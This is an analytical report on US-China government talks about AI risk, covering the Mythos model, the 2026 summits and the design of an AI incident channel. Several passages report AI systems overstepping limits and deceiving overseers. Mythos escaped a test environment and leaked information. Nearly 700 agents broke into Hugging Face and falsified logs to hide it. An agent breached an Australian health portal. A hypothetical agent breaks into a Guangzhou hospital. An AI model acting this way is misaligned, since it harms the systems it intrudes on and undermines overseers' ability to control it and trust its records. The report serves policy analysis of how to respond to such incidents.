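No official US-China meeting on AI risk took place in 2025. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, reports that the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024. Geopolitechs likewise counted the Geneva meeting as the only official AI dialogue up to that point.

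The most likely exception would be Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea at the end of October 2025. A few days before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected an agreement on tariffs, the sale of TikTok and supplies of rare earth magnets, and said Washington would not change its export controls, according to Fortune (2025). He did not list AI risk among the topics. Trump or Xi may still have raised it privately, but neither side appears to have said so.

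### Mythos and the change in Washington

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model, on 7 April 2026. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code attackers use to break in through those flaws. This work used to require scarce experts and a lot of time. Anthropic warned that such models could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at it, according to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*.

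According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic reported that Mythos found and repaired, without help, a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, and that it escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. The company said it had not deliberately trained some of these abilities, which came with general improvements to the model. It kept Mythos from the public and offered a limited version to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and others so they could find and fix their own weaknesses first.

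On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks to discuss Mythos, according to CybersecAsia. Bessent later became the lead American official for AI talks with China. His department already dealt with Beijing on trade, and it had a direct interest in AI talks because an AI that could break into banks had been developed.

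Gewirtz thinks Mythos changed minds because officials could no longer treat dangerous AI as speculation about the distant future. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the administration had shown little interest, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Neither man was in the government by then, but its actions support their accounts. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of advanced models before release.

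After Mythos, officials accepted that some models were too dangerous to spread freely, but they still did not believe that America should slow down or share authority over AI with China. Around the time the talks with Beijing were taking shape, Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

Geopolitechs gives two reasons why even an administration with these views would want to talk. If Washington makes its companies have their models reviewed before release, Chinese companies gain time to catch up unless Beijing does something similar. And if America restricts access to its most dangerous models while China publishes equivalent ones, criminals and terrorists can use the Chinese models. Both problems depend on China being close behind. Dario Amodei put the gap at six to twelve months, and the US government's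 AI testing centre reportedly found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models.

### The discussions before Trump's visit

The Iran war had delayed Trump's trip to Beijing until May, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. Most of what is known about the preparations comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | Named? | What they said |
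|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | A US Treasury official | No | AI would be on the summit agenda, including safety and threats from non-state actors |
| 6 May | People familiar with the plans, to the Wall Street Journal | No | The governments were considering recurring talks, with Bessent leading for America |
| 7 May | A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson | Yes | There was "no information available at this time" |
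| 10 May | A senior US official, to a group of reporters | No | The White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not settled its form |
| Just before the visit | Officials, to the Los Angeles Times | No | The two sides had quietly explored an emergency channel |

The Los Angeles Times reported that "shared alarm" over Mythos had prompted these quiet discussions. It did not say who took part, how often they spoke, or which government its sources worked for. Its report of the discussions is credible, because China announced a new dialogue days later and governments rarely do that without preparation. The senior official who briefed reporters was American, and if the newspaper's sources were too, its claim that Beijing was alarmed is weaker.

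The Wall Street Journal's sources gave the fullest agenda. *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, says the planned meetings would cover AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. The Decoder also reports that Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had been involved for China. Reuters, summarising the same Journal report, wrote that Beijing had not yet chosen its lead official, and said it could not immediately verify the story. Liao may have handled the preparations without being chosen to lead the talks.

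In public, China's ambassador sounded keener on AI safety than the American president. In an interview before the summit, Xie Feng called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Trump said he would remind Xi that America was ahead. Sheehan still thought it was the Americans who were pushing the subject, but stressed that he had no inside information. Xie's remarks are consistent with this, since an ambassador can welcome in general terms a proposal made by the other side.

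The Americans fairly clearly wanted to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. The best account of China's aims came later, in a July Reuters report by Laurie Chen (2026), *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*. It cited analysts who thought Beijing's priorities were Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight ones. One of her sources said Beijing wanted technical rather than political discussions. The Americans had earlier complained that the Chinese delegation in Geneva was political rather than technical.

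### Whether Mythos changed minds in Beijing

There is less evidence from Beijing, and most of it is anonymous. Sheehan heard conflicting reports from people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some officials treated Mythos as another cyber problem like those they had handled for years, while others seemed "pretty shook" and wanted to talk.

OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* relays an August Bloomberg report that officials in Beijing feared others could use Mythos against China's economy. They also asked why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. Anthropic had already refused one request in person. The New York Times reported that someone from a Chinese think-tank pressed Anthropic staff for access at an unofficial meeting in Singapore hosted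 by the Carnegie Endowment. The White House reacted with alarm, and American officials said Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*. The officials were assuming this, and the think-tank might have had its own reasons to ask.

Chinese security specialists gave more concrete reasons for worry. The consulting firm IDC's analysts in China pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals rely on open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Companies in Anthropic's programme could use Mythos to repair their systems quickly, while Chinese firms had to search for the flaws themselves. ChinaTalk found that few Chinese technology writers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims, even though some users call its model "anti-China AI".

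The most telling sign would be a policy that China adopted despite the harm to its own interests. Laurie Chen reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most powerful models, amid concern about what Mythos could do. Such limits would hurt Chinese companies that have won users abroad by giving their models away. But officials were only considering them, and four months later the planning commission promised to keep encouraging open AI development.

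This evidence suggests that Mythos worried part of the Chinese government, mainly as a weapon that Americans had and Chinese did not. That is different from fearing that an AI system might escape its operators. Officials who fear an American cyberweapon may want talks, but they may also want a Chinese Mythos as soon as possible. In June, Tang Jie of Z.AI told Elon Musk on X that China would have an equivalent model by the end of the year.

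### What the May summit produced

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The clearest official result came on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments. He did not say what it would cover, who would attend or when it would begin.

Bessent gave more detail in television interviews. He told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He listed the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment, and said the talks could start within four to eight weeks. AI Safety in China noted that Beijing had not confirmed this timetable.

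Trump was less definite. Asked on Fox News whether there would be guardrails, he said "That could be" and that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other", then added that he wanted them. A few days after the summit, the White House had still not formally announced a dialogue, according to Geopolitechs.

The statements agree on little beyond the fact that the two governments would talk about AI. Bessent's promise, which concerned keeping models away from non-state actors, was the narrower one. That goal is convenient for both governments because it restricts neither of them, but it doesn't cover a model that misbehaves while a large company controls it.

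It is also unclear how much the subject worries Beijing. Sheehan suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that China thinks less than America does about foreign terrorists with biological weapons because its leaders see terrorism as mainly a domestic threat. Gewirtz disagreed, saying that the party under Xi constantly plans for catastrophe and sees enemies everywhere. Sheehan replied that the enemy it usually has in mind is the United States. If Sheehan is right, the subject Bessent picked mattered more to Washington than to Beijing. However, the chairs of the July AI conference in Shanghai called for cooperation against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI.

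### The terms Chinese experts set

AI Safety in China collected four sets of views that Chinese experts published around the time of the visit. All the experts favoured talks, but they wanted different kinds of talks.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua made the most modest proposal. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and recommended focusing on narrow subjects where both sides clearly face the same risk, such as how to test models, what terms mean, and how to tell each other about incidents. She worried in particular that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

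Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed controls. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on which uses were unacceptable. Such an agreement would fill the largest gap in the statement, but it would require them to discuss how their nuclear forces work.

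Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set more conditions. She wanted both sides to exchange information on equal terms, and said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington wrote alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, and wanted developing countries to have a say.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think-tank, gave the strongest warning about the danger. It cited Mythos as evidence of how fast AI was advancing and said that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and America had the resources to lead the world towards a solution, which is in tension with Cai's wish to include everyone else.

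All four published before Guo's announcement, so they were mostly trying to shape the talks rather than respond to a result. Concordia AI's selection is also narrower than the range of opinion Geopolitechs describes. In that account, many Chinese analysts doubt that Washington can want shared safety while it tightens chip controls. Some suspect that America asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. Others fear that a future Congress or president would drop any agreement, or that joint testing would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies. Inspecting a model's inner workings would reveal too much, but promises would be hard to trust without inspection.

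### The American argument over talks

Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. The White House was arranging such talks that same week. Mehta explained that many officials saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

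Reactions in the Senate did not follow party lines. Semafor reported that James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks because both countries faced threats from AI. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

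Some supporters hoped to learn about Chinese AI from the talks. One was Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing. Chow reports that she asked whether America wanted to lose its ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Talks on that basis would work only while the Chinese side was careless.

Sheehan's case is better because it doesn't depend on outwitting anyone. He says Chinese companies test their models for extreme risks far less thoroughly than American companies, partly because they put so much effort into complying with their government's other rules. A dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans, so America gains if Chinese companies test more carefully. Singer likewise wants the two sides to compare how they organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave before its release. Both men see risks in sharing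 knowledge about testing. Sheehan points out that learning to test for a capability can help people build it, and Singer would withhold specialised knowledge in fields such as biology and methods for extracting sensitive data from models.

Others argued that timing favoured talks. China Books Review's *Before parity* recommended "conditional cooperation" while America was still ahead and could do more to shape the rules. This is a reasonable argument for Washington, but the suspicious Chinese analysts accuse America of doing almost exactly this. Sullivan says Chinese officials "naturally" see American proposals to limit any capability as a trap.

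Some Americans also fear a trap, in which Beijing pleads weakness to win concessions. The Los Angeles Times cites the Obama administration's cybersecurity agreements with China as an example, and says many in Washington now regret them. Geopolitechs says the same agreements could be a model for new limits on AI in cyberwarfare.

Critics most fear that Washington will concede access to chips. Singer supports talks but says Washington should reject any exchange of chips for safety promises, as it did in 2024. Such a deal would be hard to reverse, because China would keep the chips even if it broke the promises. It might also appeal less to Beijing than Americans assume. Gewirtz points out that Chinese regulators had been stopping Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips, to avoid depending on them.

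MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, tried to design talks that avoided these dangers. They proposed a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. That would protect Washington from bad bargains. But two of the three excluded subjects were close to the top of Beijing's reported list, so China would have had to attend mainly for the technical discussion it said it wanted.

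### A summer without an official session

Bessent's eight weeks ran out in mid-July without a meeting. Citing five people familiar with the plans, Laurie Chen reported on 21 July that the talks would take place in September and would be the first official AI dialogue under Trump.

Several other meetings that summer could be mistaken for official US-China talks on AI. On 30 July, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke by video for more than an hour with Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reports that they were preparing for Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), was also about trade. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)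 reports that Chinese officials and scholars met Americans, including people from the Asia Society, in Beijing on 25 August. AI was on the agenda, but the Americans did not speak for their government.

Official contacts about AI were only preparatory. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly told Americans in preparatory meetings that the talks were important. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue on AI, carried American proposals to the Chinese side. One would have asked AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. The plan for September was itself uncertain. In one version of the Reuters story, a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October", while in another the spokesperson said no meeting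 was planned.

Relations over AI had meanwhile worsened. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best American ones. American officials accused the company of distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in reply, according to The Next Web. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

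Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, listed these disputes on 3 September and criticised both governments. She wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and that Beijing had never published its own agenda for talks, so the Americans set most of the agenda. She found it remarkable that the two countries had by then gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI.

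The later disagreement over which meeting came first does not affect that conclusion, because both meetings fall after August. China's commerce ministry counts an exchange during trade talks in the United States between 20 and 23 September as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American government described the meeting planned for November as the first.

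## The incident channel and the autumn 2026 summits

The exchange that China counts as the first session took place on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two governments had established a dialogue on AI, and that the United States had proposed a system for them to alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

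By Monday, Bessent was describing the proposal as an agreement. He told CNBC that the two sides would set up an "incident line" and then discuss protocols, so that they could agree on the main dangers. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that his examples were "uncontrollable agents" and non-state actors, including hackers. In May he had talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, but the example of uncontrollable agents was new. Such an agent could belong to a large American company, so by adding this example he brought loss of control back into the official talks.

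The attack on Hugging Face in July probably explains the change. The agents were built with OpenAI's models, and Bessent said that OpenAI's managers were responsible, "not a bunch of agents". He also said that AI labs could slow down whenever they wanted to. His government had just rejected a slowdown, but he was talking about what companies owed the public, not about a policy.

### Two texts from Washington

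Xi's state visit to the United States began three days later. On 24 September, the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his new name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. He was partly right, since Beijing had also rejected a slowdown, but it was promising new AI laws as well. A few hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said that AI should always develop under human control. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) points out that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before. Xi may have had that audience in mind, but he had already used the phrase in Shanghai in July.

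The two governments then published their results within a day of each other. The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its relevant lines. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists eight items. AI is seventh, after drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo.

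Both texts announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording is so close that officials must have negotiated it, as they apparently did for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in 2024. China says the next exchange will be "in" November, and the White House says "by" November. Both texts call it the next exchange, which fits China's claim that New York was the first session better than the American view that the first was still to come.

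Neither text defines an incident, names the office that would answer a message, or specifies when the channel would open. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The most visible difference is the name. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or "SI", and says the two leaders agreed to use this term. China's list uses "AI" throughout and does not mention any such agreement. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. When the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix reported an American speech in November, it put the Chinese translation, 超级智能, in quotation marks, possibly to mark it as someone else's term (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026).

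Both governments probably mean the same thing, because Trump's officials use "SI" for all AI, including existing systems. But researchers use "superintelligence" for something that does not exist yet, so someone who took the American text literally could argue that there has never been an SI incident. Nobody is likely to argue this soon, but the engineers who run the channel will need a definition that works in both languages.

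China may also have a political reason to avoid the term. Beijing says it wants specialised AI for its industries rather than an all-powerful superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. If China signed documents about superintelligence, it would seem to admit it was in the race Trump describes.

At the end of its list, separate from the eight items, Xinhua reported that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an AI system ever caused an accident with a weapon, that memorandum might matter more than the AI channel, but neither existed yet.

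### The chip rule and the split in Washington

Bessent set out his aims for the next meeting on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, so the channel was still a plan seven weeks after Washington. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix's account reports that he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, but quotes nothing from him about AI risk.

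Six days later, just before Trump's team left for Asia, the Commerce Department tightened the export controls. The rule has two main parts, according to the Los Angeles Times. Data centres abroad that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users before they can get access to American chips. Exporters also need more licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. The first part closes a gap in the older controls, which let a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip rent time on one in another country and train its model there.

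Bessent had pushed for such a step for months. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, also wanted tougher rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was in charge of chip policy and wanted looser rules, but he lost. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that the Commerce Department issued, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint.

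The argument had become public because of a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless" and "a smear". The woman had ties to Megaspeed, a company the US government is investigating for possible chip smuggling. Bessent said on television that the Commerce Department had failed to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Asked about the dispute, Trump said one view was not to insult China and the other was to get "down and dirty", and that neither was right or wrong.

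After the trip, Bessent said that everyone in the administration was "committed to following President Trump's instructions". Officials could share that commitment and still seriously disagree, especially since Trump had just said that both sides had a point.

These divisions affect the channel because Bessent both leads the AI talks and pushed for the chip rule. Daniel Remler, who worked on the 2024 talks, thinks Bessent was signalling that cooperation on AI risk would not weaken chip controls. Pushing for the rule may protect the talks at home, since it makes it harder to accuse him of being soft on China, but it can't have helped him in Beijing. American officials say they won't negotiate over the controls, but Remler expects the Chinese to bring them up anyway.

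Staffing the channel is also a practical problem. In 2024, the Commerce Department ran the American institute that tested AI models. If the institute's successor supplies the channel's technical staff, Bessent will need help from a department he has just overruled.

### Written and spoken results at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout reports no agreement on AI and doesn't mention the incident channel or the dialogue. It quotes Trump on Taiwan and bilateral relations, but not on AI.

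The American account sounded more ambitious. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, in The Straits Times). The same day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". The phrase comes from Frudd's (2026) Epoch Times report, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, which does not say what the guardrails are. The newspaper asked the White House for more detail but had received no reply by publication.

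VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement.

| What the leaders agreed or wanted | Date in 2026 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | September | Both governments' texts |
| A channel for AI incidents | September | Both governments' texts |
| AI always under human control | 19 November | The Chinese readout, as Xi's opinion |
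| "Moderate regulations for safety purposes" | 19 November | Trump's remarks to Fox News |
| Humans involved in military decisions | 20 November | Bessent's CNBC interview |
| "Joint guardrails" | 20 November | Trump's press conference |

In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported. The leaders could therefore agree on a text when they wanted one, although repeating an old formula is much easier than drafting a new one about AI. Still, the lack of a text for the military AI agreement suggests that it was either very general or not yet finished.

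Bessent has described it in different ways. In one version, humans are involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing its target. In another, AI must not act autonomously in "major" military actions. In a third, no major operation may begin without a human, which would allow a commander to approve an attack and then leave thousands of smaller decisions to machines. The difference matters to both armed forces. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think-tank. Liao told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Human involvement would then mean only approving the machine's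 recommendations.

The Lima statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen agreement might cover all of warfare, but so far only Americans have described it. Xi may have repeated his general line about human control, and Bessent may have turned it into a military promise. Or Xi may have agreed to the promise, and his officials may have left it out of the readout. A statement from the Chinese foreign ministry would settle the question.

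Trump's tone had changed more than Xi's. In September he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. In November he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate" regulation, though not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He did not name any rules.

### The missing follow-up

Bessent had planned to meet He Lifeng in Shenzhen. According to the Los Angeles Times, they were going to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models, and the channel. The meeting would have been the November exchange that both governments had promised in writing.

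Bessent and He probably did not hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post's report of 3 December, says that they "did not appear" to hold one and that the status of the dialogue and the channel is unclear. That wording allows for an unannounced meeting, or one between less senior officials, but each government had a good reason to announce any meeting, since it would have shown that they had kept their promise.

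Bessent's remarks about Nvidia offer another clue. Before the trip, one official said Bessent would raise the scandal in his own meetings with the Chinese. Afterwards, according to Mint, Bessent said it had not come up in his conversation with them. If so, he either did not have the planned meeting or dropped the subject. The clue is weak, though, because Reuters reported him as speaking only about the meeting between Trump and Xi.

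The work Bessent had described in his speech was technical, and leaders don't negotiate incident thresholds. The two governments could still claim that their leaders' conversation was the promised exchange, since Bessent described a "robust discussion" that included AI.

Nobody has explained in public why the follow-up did not take place. The chip rule is an obvious possible cause, because it came out three days before the summit and hurt the host country. But even before the rule came out, Chinese officials had declined to tell the Los Angeles Times whether they expected progress. A crowded schedule, which included a three-way meeting with Putin, could also be the reason. The next good opportunity was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where officials expected Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time that year.

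### How a channel would work

People often compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The telephone is the easy part. For an AI incident, most of the work happens before anyone sends a message:

1. A company discovers that one of its AI systems has done something dangerous and tells its own government.
2. Officials compare the incident with a definition and a threshold that both countries have accepted.
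3. If it is serious enough, a named office in one country contacts a named office in the other.
4. The message says what happened, which systems are affected, and what the sender is doing about it.
5. The other government checks as much of this as it can, and replies.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The September texts don't mention this step, although a government can't share information about incidents it doesn't know about. China's planning commission promised compulsory disclosure in November, but the law that would require it has not appeared.

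Bessent wants AI developers to be liable for what their agents do, which could make this step harder in the United States. Liability would give developers a reason to build safer agents, but also a reason to keep quiet about incidents, because a report to the government could become evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation regulators have long dealt with this problem by protecting people who report mistakes promptly, and AI regulators could do something similar.

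The second step requires a shared definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term would mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in, or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it, though it might pass on a warning about criminals.

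For the third step, Triolo would want dedicated technical staff to run the channel, who could work in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also wants designated contacts, as well as incident categories and emergency procedures. Finding the right office may be harder in Beijing than in Washington. He Lifeng is a trade negotiator. The internet regulator knows the companies, the state security ministry knows about cyberattacks, and China's AI safety association knows the foreign institutes but has no power over companies. If China chose the state security ministry, American companies would worry about what happened to their information.

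Some incidents would have to skip most of these steps. Sisson says both leaders should be told quickly if AI disrupts the systems that control nuclear weapons. Technical staff could take days to agree on a classification, which would be too long for the leaders to wait.

### A hospital break-in as a test case

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes from the test and breaks into the patient records of a hospital in Guangzhou. The hospital sees an intrusion from American servers, but the company may not have noticed anything.

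Something close to this has already happened twice. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack, but China would have more reason to suspect one.

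The Hugging Face case also shows that the steps may start in the victim's country instead of the developer's. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the Guangzhou case, the Chinese government could therefore know about the break-in for a week before the American government had anything to report. Beijing would then send the first message, asking whether an American AI was responsible, so the channel would have to handle questions as well as admissions.

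Whether Beijing should send it depends on the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent in Guangzhou copied records but left the hospital running, it would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

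Chan's test would produce fewer messages, which matters if each has to pass through cautious bureaucracies. But it could delay a message until after a hospital has closed, and the risk of misunderstanding begins as soon as someone discovers the intruder. A reasonable compromise would be to report any unauthorised access to hospitals, power grids, banks and government systems, and other break-ins only if they cause serious harm.

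The message would need to help the hospital as well as calm the government. Hugging Face had trouble getting help in July. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that when staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China instead. A Chinese hospital would need to know which flaw the agent had used and how to shut the agent out. But the same flaw might exist in thousands of American systems, and a description of it would also be useful to Chinese spies. Triolo says the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

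Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that an AI hotline would be "a step in the right direction", but that it was unclear how either country would convince the other that it was not attacking on purpose. The company's logs would be the obvious evidence, but AI agents have already falsified logs, and Chinese investigators would not trust American ones anyway. Participants in the unofficial talks in Thailand struggled with the same problem for weapons.

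The American side could offer a partial check without any logs by announcing exactly when the company would shut the agent down, so that the hospital could see whether the intrusion stopped then. That would show that the Americans had identified the right system and could control it. It would not prove that the break-in was an accident, since an intelligence agency can also switch off its own software, and might even blame a runaway agent for an operation that someone had caught. It may be impossible to prove intent, but a quick and accurate message would make an accident more believable than silence would.

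The reverse case is harder. If an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model broke into a hospital in Ohio, the developer might not know, since anyone could be running the model. China's government would then have no company report to pass on and could truthfully say it did not know who was responsible. Frudd quotes Bessent as saying in November that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". But the attack on Hugging Face did not come from a Chinese model, and Bessent himself had blamed OpenAI's managers for it in September.

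### Whether anyone would answer

Other hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, called on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese army did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

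China has also cut off contacts over unrelated disputes. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. Chinese officials may treat a communication line as a favour they can withdraw, whereas Americans treat it as a safety device. That difference would be most harmful in a political crisis, when a strange intrusion at a hospital would be most likely to look deliberate.

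Sun answers part of this by saying that the mechanism doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to admit that they are vulnerable to the same things. That is a good argument for setting up the channel, but a weaker argument that anyone will use it, because the Chinese army was presumably just as vulnerable to an accidental war in 2023. Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel is easily achievable but also asks whether the two governments would use it effectively.

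An agreement to report honestly can also fail. In 2015, during an earlier state visit by Xi, the two governments promised not to use cyberattacks to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping their companies. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on that intent. An incident channel has the same weakness whenever a government says an incident was accidental.

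The dispute over distillation could do more immediate damage. On 8 September, twelve days before the New York meeting, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

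These companies are among the first China would need incident reports from, and they now have reason to fear that whatever they disclose will end up in an American indictment or sanctions list. The Americans might also want to treat distillation as an incident, since Wu's list of possible definitions includes a stolen model. That would be a mistake, because it would fill the channel with accusations that the other side always denies, and the staff would learn to ignore it. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggests leaving distillation for later meetings, after the two sides have built some trust.

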